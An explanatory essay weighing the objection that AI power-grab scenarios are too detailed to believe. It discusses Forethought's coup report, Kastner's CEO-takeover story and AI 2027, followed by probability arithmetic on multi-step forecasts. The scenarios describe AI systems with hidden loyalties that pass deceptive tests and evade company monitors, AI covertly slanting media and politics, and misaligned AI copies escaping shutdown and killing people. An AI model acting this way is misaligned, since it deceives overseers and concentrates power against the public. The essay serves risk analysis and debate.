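# Are AI power-grab scenarios too detailed to believe? The objection and the replies

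## AI power-grab scenarios and the objection to them

In an AI power grab, one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence to take control of one or more states without legitimate authority. Nobody has carried one out yet. Several researchers have described how one might happen, sometimes in general terms and sometimes as a story with dates, job titles and a named plotter. Such a story is a scenario, which its writer offers as one possibility and not necessarily as a forecast. Many readers find these scenarios hard to believe, in large part because of the detail that makes them vivid.

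A related and better-known idea is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own goals, even if no human wants them to. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares the two scenarios in three steps each. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In the takeover, the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended, and it seizes power for itself. In the coup, a small group controls the AI, and the AI seizes power for the group.

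Someone can fear an AI takeover without fearing that people will use AI to seize power, and vice versa. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Success at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, may make an AI takeover less likely while giving a human plotter a more dependable tool. The two risks can also overlap, since a plotter might seize power with systems that only pretend to serve him, then soon lose it to them.

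Both ideas also differ from the broader worry about concentrated power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs limit the term in their title to cases in which a few people disempower the majority so thoroughly that nobody can reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats power grabs as one route to this outcome, alongside sheer wealth and the erosion of the public's ability to understand events. A coup in a single country could succeed and still fall well short of this outcome.

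### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. It is a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI and calls an AI power grab an "AI-enabled coup".

The argument starts from the fact that dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Mature democracies seldom see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI could do the work of all these people, a plotter would no longer have to win them over. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, and a new ruler could discard even the allies who had helped him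 take power.

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence, and can run robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. In 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of the day, but noted that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years. Forethought sees three risk factors given AI this capable.

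One scenario is an AI workforce loyal to whoever heads an institution. Forethought gives a military example. Tension with a rival state is rising, and officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey him. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the hurry nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive. A leader may want obedient robots for ordinary reasons and realize only later that they make a coup possible.

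Another scenario involves secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely to attempt this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also try. Once AI systems do most of the work of building AI systems, the executive could have the current generation make the next one secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to its successor, until one is running military equipment. Testing the systems when the military buys them might then be too late, because they could put great effort into passing. Forethought conceded that the deception developers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods would also improve.

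Forethought also considers exclusive access to the most capable AI. It expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, as the first company to automate its own research pulls ahead, or as a government merges the projects into one. It expects access to narrow within each developer too, as companies restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer staff and AI replaces the researchers who now need the best models for their work. At the extreme, one person could have millions of superhuman systems helping him while auditors, rivals and legislators had only weaker ones.

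Forethought therefore expects the plotters to be heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who are already near the top. Four of its routes to power involve military AI. The robots may have a flawed command structure, secret loyalties or vulnerabilities that let the plotter hack them, or the plotter may use automated factories to build a private force quickly and in secret. None of these requires control of the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the other forces from intervening. In other routes, which don't need robots, a head of state might use superhuman political advice to win elections, prosecute opponents selectively and weaken the checks on his office. Or a few officers might hack the advisory system the whole army relies on, so that every commander hears at once that the coup has already succeeded.

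### Why the writers tell stories

Forethought includes several short stories alongside its arguments. In the one that combines all three risk factors, the US government merges work on the most advanced AI systems into Project Prometheus in 2030 and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Once his AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear what Pentagon officials would do with the technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult proposes a solution, and he has every later system built with a hidden loyalty to him. Outside testers fail to detect the loyalty, and the military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that share it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

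Forethought labels this an illustration, and it would be odd to read it as a prediction about 2030. 80,000 Hours tells its own invented story about a company called Apex AI. It says that the story is stylised and that events could go in many other ways, but that the story conveys the worry more concretely. Detailed stories also let sceptics identify the particular step they doubt, and they help in designing safeguards. For most of the rules it recommends, Forethought describes a route to a power grab that the rule would block. Armed forces are harder to capture through a secret loyalty if they develop their AI with several independent suppliers, and dividing command of the robots among several officers stops any one of them from ordering a coup. It would be hard to draw up such a list from a general warning about concentrated power.

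The genre is older than the report. The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the "Omega Team", a secretive group inside a company that uses its AI to make a fortune, then build a media empire, and finally run the world. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company over a few years to two alternative endings. In one, AI takes over, and in the other, a small committee controls the strongest AI.

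### Too many steps

Critics object that AI power-grab scenarios chain together too many uncertain steps, that they assume unusually competent and united plotters, and that no event could refute them. A reader can accept one of these objections while rejecting the others.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) states the complaint about steps clearly. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, argues that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by force only if it wanted to, was physically able to defeat or deter armies, and was given the means by careless humans. Each condition involves many obstacles. Steckler grants that none is insurmountable on its own, which makes the scenarios easy to defend, because a defender can say of each obstacle that a superintelligence would find a way past it. But a takeover requires every obstacle to be overcome, and Steckler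 bases his case on the "compounding unlikelihood" of that happening.

Three terms from elementary probability make the reasoning easier to follow. A conjunction is the event that several things all happen. If a traveller must catch a bus and then a train, the chance that both run on time is no higher than the chance that the bus does. A disjunction is the event that at least one of several things happens. If the traveller could reach the station by bus, taxi or a neighbour's car, the chance that at least one is available is no lower than the chance that the most reliable one is. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, a train might be late on 10% of all mornings but on 50% of snowy mornings.

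Reeves's coup requires several things to all happen. The government has to merge the projects, Reeves has to get the job with few limits on his authority, the testers have to miss the hidden loyalty, the military has to buy what he builds, and so on. Each added step either lowers the probability of the whole story or leaves it unchanged. How much it lowers the probability depends on how likely the step is given the others, and these steps are not independent. If one project is far ahead of all others, outside testers are more likely to miss a hidden loyalty, and the military is also more likely to buy from that project. Forethought makes this point about its risk factors, arguing that they interact in ways that make the danger greater than if they were independent. So the number of steps alone does not determine how improbable the story is.

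Steckler writes about AI takeover, so his reasoning needs adjusting before it applies to human plotters. The condition that the AI must want power is no longer needed, and human ambition needs no special explanation, although the scenario now requires an ambitious person in the right post at the right time. The condition about carelessness also changes. People would have to be very careless to hand an army to a rogue AI, but a president who asks for obedient robots already has lawful command of the forces and may need others to do little more than go along.

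Steckler's account of how slowly armed forces change applies here almost unchanged. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment by hand and off the internet. Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department ran part of its nuclear command system on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

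A human plotter faces the same shortage of robots to command. This is a reason to doubt the routes that depend on a flawed command structure, secret loyalties in weapons or hacking, because all three require a military that has already deployed autonomous systems widely. It is a weaker objection to a secret private force, which would be limited mainly by the time it takes to build factories and weapons. It is barely an objection to the scenario in which a head of state dismantles a constitution using better advice than anyone else can get.

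Other critics have made the complaint about steps in passing. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, finds each successive passage of that story less likely than the one before, and objects that it contains no serious analysis of alternatives. Zershaaneh Qureshi, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar doubt about human power grabs with Hadshar. Qureshi shares the general worry, but said that such a story begins to feel "a bit sci-fi" once someone spells out the details. She asked whether it required extreme assumptions about an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.

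Hadshar agreed that the outcome would be far more extreme than anything in the past. She argued from the premises that AI will eventually do most or all human work and that a fairly small set of actors will have much more of this labour than everyone else. She expected a significant gap even without a large intelligence explosion, though one would widen it. She also expected events to be messier than a single coup, with wealth and public confusion contributing to the outcome. Her argument needs considerably fewer steps than a detailed scenario because it only claims a tendency, which makes it easier to believe than any one story but harder to picture.

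### Plotters who are too able and too united

AI power-grab scenarios have few characters, and the main character tends to get what he wants. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* compares many AI doom scenarios with films, which have fewer characters and simpler plots than real history. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that a coordinated worldwide operation which nobody detects "presupposes impossible logistics". Both pieces are about AI takeover, but the objection should be stronger when the plotters are human, because human conspirators quarrel, leak and lose their nerve. The scenario writers reply that AI lets a conspiracy involve fewer people. Reeves, for example, confides only in a machine. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI can replace human accomplices, and in October 2026 two scholars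 of authoritarian rule gave reasons to doubt that it can.

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, observes that AI lets autocrats see far more than before, but that they still rely on people to do the coercing, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a sound point about surveillance, but Forethought and its critics disagree about whether it will still hold once robots can make the arrests.

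Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes the mechanics in more detail. The essay summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. Dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, since the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to stage a coup. AI seems to offer a way out, because a ruler can use it to watch his subordinates or replace them. But somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge that person's work. He ends up dependent on a smaller and less transparent group, whom Gunitsky and Schneier call digital praetorians, after the Roman imperial guard that eventually sold the throne. If a challenger marched on the capital, these engineers could delay the system's alerts by a few hours while they made a deal with him.

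Gunitsky offers some evidence that rulers already feel this dependence. When technology workers began to leave Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin gave them deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Subordinates have also resisted surveillance. China's Zero Trust system compared records across more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to roll it back, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Most autocracies cannot build frontier AI, so they must rent it from foreign companies whose governments can cut off the supply.

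This argument holds only while AI needs human keepers. Gunitsky thinks it will for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him the opposite, and Forethought assumes systems that can do AI research themselves. The argument is also a stronger objection to a coup by a head of state than to one by the head of an AI company. A head of state who replaced his henchmen with AI would come to depend on people like the head of an AI company. That dependence makes his coup look fragile, but if anything it makes a coup by the company head look more worrying. The company head would still have to fear his own engineers until he could do without them.

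### Nothing that could count against them

The remaining objection is that the scenarios are hard to prove wrong. Forethought sets no date by which a coup should have occurred, so a year without one doesn't weaken its case. A critic who refutes one story may be told that it was only an illustration. Concealment makes the scenarios even harder to test. An honest AI system would produce a clean security test, but the test also comes back clean in the story of Reeves. In the Apex story, people hear from the news and their personal AI advisers that there is little to worry about, so public calm is consistent with that scenario too. None of this makes the scenarios false, and an actual conspiracy would presumably look much the same from outside. But it does mean that some of the most natural reassurances are weaker evidence than they seem.

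Published versions of this objection tend to address related fears. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, writes about human extinction. He argues that there are no past cases from which to calculate odds, so percentages express a speaker's confidence, and reading them like lottery odds creates an "illusion of precision". Power grabs have somewhat more precedent, since Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, although none of those plotters had advanced AI.

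In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) finds that news media treat the forecast scenario of an AI-driven cyber catastrophe as itself evidence of the threat. Readers of power-grab scenarios could make the same mistake. A well-made scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but showing that the sequence is likely requires other evidence.

### The replies

Defenders of the scenarios respond to the objection about the number of steps by pointing out that there are several routes to a power grab. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) tabulates some that run through heads of government and others that run through company leaders, and disbelieving one doesn't rule out the rest. Defenders respond to doubts about plotters with surprises from history. Davidson, for example, reminded 80,000 Hours that Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo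 Chávez came to power and removed most of the checks on his power. Defenders also argue that even if the probability is low or unknowable, a precaution can be worthwhile when the potential harm is great enough.

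## One scenario examined: a company chief takes over

Whether a scenario has too many steps depends on which steps its outcome needs, and readers can judge that only by examining a specific scenario. Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, October 2025) is a good example because he states his assumptions at the start and mentions alternatives to much of his plot. Kastner borrows the fictional company, dates and pace of progress from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. He calls his version one plausible story among a few that seem to him about equally likely.

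The story opens in July 2027 at OpenBrain, whose AI systems now do most of the company's research. Its CEO hopes to cure cancer and fix the climate, but he also likes being in control, and he expects the government to push him aside once it understands what he has built. With the help of an AI that answers only to him, he bypasses the company's safeguards and makes its AI systems secretly loyal to him. A committee of officials and company leaders takes charge of OpenBrain but doesn't notice this. The president merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's, and the AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces, covertly improving the CEO's reputation and hampering his rivals. An ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people, until the president is a figurehead and China negotiates with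 the CEO first.

### What Kastner assumes

Kastner assumes that researchers solve alignment in time, and that checking what goals an AI has remains harder than giving it goals, so nobody catches the coup in progress. Kastner also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the company's CEO wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

He treats these assumptions as uncertain. He thinks the one about alignment "might very well be false", and a footnote adds that the scenario requires alignment to be solvable without a slowdown led by the government. If such a slowdown were necessary, officials would be watching the company closely and the CEO would have much less room to plot.

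OpenBrain's commanding lead soon looked doubtful too. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, noted that several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026. In its new scenario, two competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month. OpenBrain's AI is misaligned rather than loyal to a plotter, but testers still face much the same problem of finding a hidden goal. The president orders OpenBrain's AI and a competitor's to test each other. The results are ambiguous but worrying enough that the White House shuts down OpenBrain's AI, although copies have already escaped. In Kastner's scenario, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to six months. The rivals' AIs also test OpenBrain's but find nothing, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining suspicions to envy. Neither scenario is evidence of what would happen, and the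 newer one also assumes a more competent government, but the comparison suggests that the plot in Kastner's scenario could well fail without the lead.

Kastner leaves readers to decide how implausible the power-hungry CEO is. He notes that fear of such a person helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. In an email that emerged from the Musk v. Altman lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever warned against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". This shows that insiders took the possibility seriously, not that any of them would try to seize power. But the story doesn't depend on a villain as ambitious as "power-hungry" suggests. When he corrupts the AI, he mainly fears losing control of his company, and he puts off deciding whether to use the AI's loyalty at all.

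### Which details the outcome needs

A detail is essential if the outcome could not happen without it, and illustrative if another detail could replace it without changing the outcome. Which details are essential depends on how broadly the outcome is described. If the outcome is that a CEO rules through secretly loyal AI, his job and the secrecy are essential by definition, but if it is an AI power grab of any kind, both are illustrative. The broader description is a fairer test because Kastner himself warns against designing policy around his scenario alone. In his endnotes and footnotes, he offers alternatives to most of the details the story adds to its assumptions.

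| What happens in the story | Alternatives Kastner mentions |
|---|---|
| A CEO plots almost alone | A head of state in the US or China, or a small group |
| The AI is secretly loyal to him | A loyalty that insiders can see, or privileged access to the strongest AI |
| The government merges rival projects into OpenBrain's | OpenBrain buys most of the new chips, or its AI subverts the rival systems |
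| The AI slants opinion and an ally wins the presidency | A military coup, or the CEO becomes vice-president and the AI helps remove the president |
| The CEO shares the world with China | He takes control of all of it |
| Events begin in 2027 and move very fast | Other dates and other speeds of AI progress |

Everything in the left-hand column is therefore illustrative, at least in its details. But a scenario that drops one of these details needs something else in its place. If the AI's loyalty is open, for example, the CEO no longer has to deceive his staff, but the people who notice must be loyal to him or feel powerless to intervene. If he stages a military coup, he no longer needs a friendly president, but he does need armed forces that depend on his AI.

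After these substitutions, five conditions remain. Someone with access to the most advanced AI must want power and try to get it. The AI must reliably do what that person wants. It must be far better than anything his opponents have. The people who could stop him must fail to notice or to act in time. Finally, he must use his advantage in AI to gain control of a government, by force or persuasion.

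The objection about stacked detail doesn't apply to most of what makes the story vivid. A reader who doubts that the CEO's ally would win in 2028 has a reason to doubt this story but hardly any reason to doubt AI power grabs in general. The objection does apply to the list of five conditions, because all five must hold, each is uncertain, and Kastner himself thinks some could well fail. He expects that "an appropriately concerned government" could stop insiders from making AI systems loyal to themselves. His colleagues' guesses at the chance that a CEO will become dictator, if AI takeover doesn't happen, still range from 2% to 20%. A critic who disputes those figures should argue about the five conditions rather than the election.

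One reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site proposes variants of the scenario. Some only change who takes power, such as a president instead of the CEO. Others remove a condition the plot relies on, for example by giving two or three companies equally capable AI, or by giving OpenBrain good security against its own CEO. A power grab that could still succeed after those changes would be much harder to dismiss as a product of its details.

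### An obedient AI that nobody can inspect

Kastner admits that two of his assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is unclear how its developers can make sure it has the right ones.

The assumptions don't strictly contradict each other. A training method might work dependably even though no later test could confirm the result. Kastner also suggests that good tests might exist but institutions might fail to run them. This possibility removes most of the tension, because one assumption is then about technology and the other about management. It also makes the coup easier to prevent. Kastner recommends that AI companies become more transparent to the government and the public, and set up oversight that no employee can tamper with. He thinks preventing a secret loyalty would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

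If the tests are inadequate, the plotter can't tell whether the AI is loyal any better than anyone else can. Kastner points out that a CEO using a loyal AI would look basically identical, from outside, to an AI using a CEO whom it will later discard. The CEO would have to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead, and Kastner hopes this might deter some people. It doesn't deter the CEO in the story, for the believable reason that he talks the plan over with one of the systems he would have to trust and becomes convinced it will work.

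A reader on the project's site asked whether developers might find it simpler to align an AI with a single person than with something as abstract as liberal democracy. The reply was that aligning a superintelligence with even one person probably involves the hard part of the problem, and that nobody knows how to do it. A would-be dictator would therefore need much the same technical breakthrough as everyone else.

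Secrecy may make his problem worse. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that a hidden loyalty gives an AI a built-in motive to scheme. Kastner's AI has to pass its loyalty on to its successor without alerting the company's monitors, and an AI that can do this with one set of goals can probably do it with any other. If this is right, some attempted power grabs would end in AI takeover instead, which would make Kastner's outcome less likely without making the world safer.

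### One plotter or several

The CEO confides only in an AI, as Reeves does in Forethought's story. In a footnote, Kastner asks whether a small group would be more likely to succeed, but leaves the question open. A group would have more ways into the company's systems, and each person who joined would be one fewer potential whistleblower. But powerful AI may make human allies largely unnecessary. Kastner adds that many of the most prominent authoritarian regimes today look more like one person's takeover than a small group's conspiracy, even if the dictator used people who knew little of the overall plan.

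His point about whistleblowers is only about the people who agree to join. But people have to be told about the plan before they can agree to it, and anyone who refuses becomes a witness. Estimating how often real conspiracies leak would require looking at historical cases. The comparison with present-day dictators is also loose, because they still depend on human soldiers and officials.

Having only one plotter does answer the objection that the conspirators would have to be unusually united. The objection that they would need unusual ability remains, but it now applies to the AI, which has to supply the skill and discretion that accomplices would otherwise have brought. The CEO also needs help from a few employees who don't know what he is planning, so the scenario depends on their not asking about it.

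### Can a slight bias make a dictator?

The sharpest criticism on LessWrong was of a later step, in which the CEO already has his secretly loyal AI and must use it to gain political power. A sceptical commenter observed that the AI only slightly hampers the CEO's opponents and slightly slants the media, never enough for anyone to notice. The commenter doubted that this could improve the CEO's prospects by more than a "Bayes factor of 10". The commenter thought a CEO without such an AI would have so little chance of becoming dictator that even a tenfold improvement would leave him unlikely to succeed.

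A factor of this kind multiplies the odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. If the CEO starts at 0.1%, his odds are 1 to 999, and the same factor raises them to 10 to 999, or about 1%. In general, multiplying the odds by *k* turns a probability *p* into *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*). A tenfold shift would raise his chance from 10% to 53%, while starting from 1% he would need a factor of 99 to reach 50%.

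So the sceptic's conclusion depends on the starting figure as well as on the factor. Kastner replied that the CEO begins with power and prestige, and is the kind of person who could rise this way, "at least at first", with luck and political skill. This is reasonable for the early steps. Kastner compares the post of special adviser to Peter Thiel's role in the first Trump administration and Elon Musk's at the beginning of the second. But neither man reduced the president to a figurehead, so these precedents do little to raise the starting figure for the final outcome.

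The sceptic had also assumed that the AI was merely superhuman at politics, until someone pointed out that *AI 2027* rates the same AI as "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027. The sceptic accepted the correction and now thought that this sort of manipulation would be more likely than not to succeed. The most important assumption in this part of the story is therefore the AI's political ability, about which Kastner says far less than he does about events inside OpenBrain. The sceptic knew people who reject that assumption, doubting both that AI would become so skilled at politics in the first few years of an intelligence explosion and that the skill would be worth so much.

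Kastner tentatively thinks that an AI with only the political skill of the best humans would already have a good chance if it also knew what everyone wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. Another commenter similarly argued that a single robot would have to be an extraordinary fighter to defeat the US Army, but a million robots might manage it with ordinary expertise.

The sceptic answered that a few years ago TikTok could have slanted what its users saw about as effectively as this AI does, but doubted that it could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. Large shifts in power are hard to bring about without the losers noticing, so an AI attempting one would probably have to act fairly blatantly and then cover it up. Another participant objected that there is research evidence that AI nudges large categories of people, but none that it gets particular individuals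 to do particular things.

The AI in the story has more ways to influence people than a video app does. It writes speeches for both the CEO and his competitors, shapes what most social media sites show, and may be advising the president. But it gains this reach only because earlier steps have succeeded. TikTok is reasonable evidence of what slanted media can do alone, but a poor guide to what an AI could do once every ambitious person relied on its advice.

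Kastner originally wrote a military coup. He replaced it because he thought a superintelligence that could use robots to disempower the human military could probably find a less heavy-handed method. He may be right, but the change makes the story harder to assess. Former officers such as Steckler can say how many weapons an AI could realistically control, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how much influence it would take to make Congress defer to a businessman.

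### Too much detail and too little

Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes the opposite complaint about stories of human extinction. He says they contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science of misaligned AI but cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". He considers this backwards, because he has always assumed that machines could surpass people and wants to know how and why they would kill nearly everyone. His main example is the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI takes over.

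He is right about the proportions. *AI 2027* explains in seven stages how the goals of its fictional systems develop, from their earliest training to the tests that fail to expose them. It also gives the month in which AI reaches each of four levels of ability. The passage in which humanity dies, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, is about sixty words long. The AI uses biological weapons to kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

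One defence of such brevity is an analogy with chess. A weak player can be sure of losing to a much stronger one without being able to predict the moves. Kaveh rejects the analogy because a chessboard has none of the friction of the physical world, where moving the materials for a machine civilisation around the world takes a long time.

Kaveh's point about materials hardly applies to Kastner's scenario, because the CEO needs to move very little to become the power behind a president. The complaint about skipping the hard part does apply. Kastner spends more of the story on two months inside OpenBrain than on everything after the 2028 election. In those later years, Congress passes a disastrous law and retreats when the CEO urges it to, and his dominance goes from a joke to an accepted fact. Kastner doesn't describe the courts, the state governors, the opposition party or the next election,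 though any of them could give the CEO's enemies a way to resist.

A scenario can therefore be too detailed in some parts and too vague in others. Exact dates and plot turns make a particular story less probable. A vague passage leaves out steps that also have to happen, so readers can't tell how improbable those steps are. Together, the two faults could mislead readers more than either would alone, if the careful early pages make them trust the vague later ones. Psychologists have studied a related error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

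Kastner could fill the gap the way his footnotes explain how the CEO gets rid of rival AI projects, where he states what has to happen and gives several ways it could. For the last step, he could set out what Congress, the courts and the voters would have to allow before a CEO could rule through a president, and give a few reasons why each of them might allow it. That would work better than adding a court case and a midterm election to the story, which would fill the gap but again invite the objection that the scenario depends on too many details.

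## The arithmetic of many steps and many routes

Steckler's argument about compounding unlikelihood multiplies the chances of many steps, while the reply that there are many routes to a power grab combines the chances of many alternatives. Elementary probability has an exact rule for each, but people easily misuse both rules, and the two mistakes push the estimate in opposite directions.

### Multiplying the steps

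For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, in which P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying P(B given A) by P(A) therefore gives P(A and B), and repeating the process adds C and any further steps. The steps don't have to be independent, but each probability has to be conditional on all the steps before it.

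The product is very sensitive to these figures. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten steps at 90% give 35%.

| Number of steps | 50% each | 80% each | 90% each | 95% each | 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Few people could say whether they think a political event is 80% or 90% likely. But if a scenario has ten steps, giving each step 90% instead of 80% roughly triples the probability of the whole scenario. With 20 steps, the probability rises about tenfold.

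Common causes make the conditional figures hard to get right. Suppose that Reeves, the plotter in Forethought's story, needs three things to happen: outside testers miss the hidden loyalty, the military buys his systems, and no rival's AI exposes him. Suppose also, using invented figures, that his project has an even chance of being far ahead of all others, and that each step has a 90% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Before we know whether it is ahead, each step has a 50% chance, and someone who multiplies the three 50% figures together gets 12.5%.

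That answer is much too low. If the testers miss the loyalty, the probability that the project is far ahead rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that the military buys the systems is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it does buy them, the chance of the third step is 89%. The chance of all three steps is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%. For six such steps it is about 27%, while the careless method gives 1.6%.

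Dependence between steps can also make the plot less likely to succeed. A government worried enough to merge the rival AI projects may also be worried enough to watch the merged project closely, so the first step of the scenario could make a later one less likely. A critic who multiplies unconditional probabilities is therefore making a mistake, but the result could be too low or too high, depending on how the steps are related.

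### Trump's six stages

The best-known example of the mistake is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate, from an early free-for-all, through the first state contests, to the accumulation of delegates and the party convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

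By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to do. Silver's figures implied only a 25% chance at that point, since two stages remained. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate an error he thought was common, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and presents the small result as a discovery about the world.

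Yudkowsky thinks several faults tend to occur together. People use unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. He suspects that Silver estimated Trump's chances in the late stages by picturing the Trump of August 2015 rather than one who had already won a string of primaries. Even people who know about conditional probability update too little, because imagining a surprise doesn't change their minds as much as living through one. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, or that the outcome may not require that stage. Yudkowsky didn't think this last fault was critical to Silver's forecast, although Trump did win enough delegates to avoid a contested convention.

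Finally, people prefer middling numbers. To match the market's 74%, a forecaster would have had to give Trump something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of surviving the convention. Yudkowsky observes that such figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to point to. A person who won't use high figures can make any outcome look improbable by adding stages. Suppose an outcome has a real probability of 90% and is split into 20 equally likely stages. Each stage then needs a probability of 99.5%. A cautious person who gives each one 95% will conclude that the outcome has a 36% chance. A sceptic who wants the outcome to look improbable will also be tempted to list more stages.

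The market price is compatible with Silver's low starting figure, even though the events of March refuted his flat 50% for the last stages. If Trump had about a 40% chance at each of the first four stages, and a 74% chance of surviving the last two once he had passed those, his chance at the outset was 0.4⁴ × 0.74, which is again about 2%.

Silver later came to think that the odds had been too long. In May 2016 he wrote, in an article quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter under the title *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". He also said, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, that his early forecasts hadn't come from a statistical model and that a single event is a poor test of a probability. The gap between the two forecasts is smaller than it looks, because raising the probability of each of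 the six stages from 50% to 70% raises the overall probability from about 2% to 12%.

Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was unimpressed by the revision. Wang ran a competing forecast based on polls, which had pointed clearly to Trump by January. He suspected that the new number was high enough to save embarrassment but low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that Silver would have published it if Trump had lost. A reader of Wang's site explained that the number seemed to come from six to eight earlier candidates whom Silver considered comparable, all of whom lost. A standard formula for small samples, (wins + 1) / (attempts + 2), gives 10% for no wins in eight attempts and 12.5% for no wins in six. Another reader asked why Jesse Jackson, Gary Hart and Herman Cain should count as comparable to Trump. The formula can't determine which cases are comparable,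 and any attempt to count past coups as precedents for an AI power grab will face the same difficulty.

### Is it a fallacy at all?

Yudkowsky ended his post by advising people never to reason in stages. He offered as a much worse example than Silver's an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics would succeed, meaning that someone frozen after death would one day be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had done what Yudkowsky asked. He had stated in a footnote that each figure was conditional on everything before it having gone well. He had left out alternative routes because he could see only one that mattered. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the answer had been high enough.

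Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a run of successes and then reason as if one had really seen it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's own subject, cryonics. If the early steps all went well, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, in which case somebody would probably be working on revival technology too. Kaufman's list had roughly 30 entries, and to estimate each conditional probability properly, he would have had to work out what the whole world would look like if everything earlier on the list had gone well.

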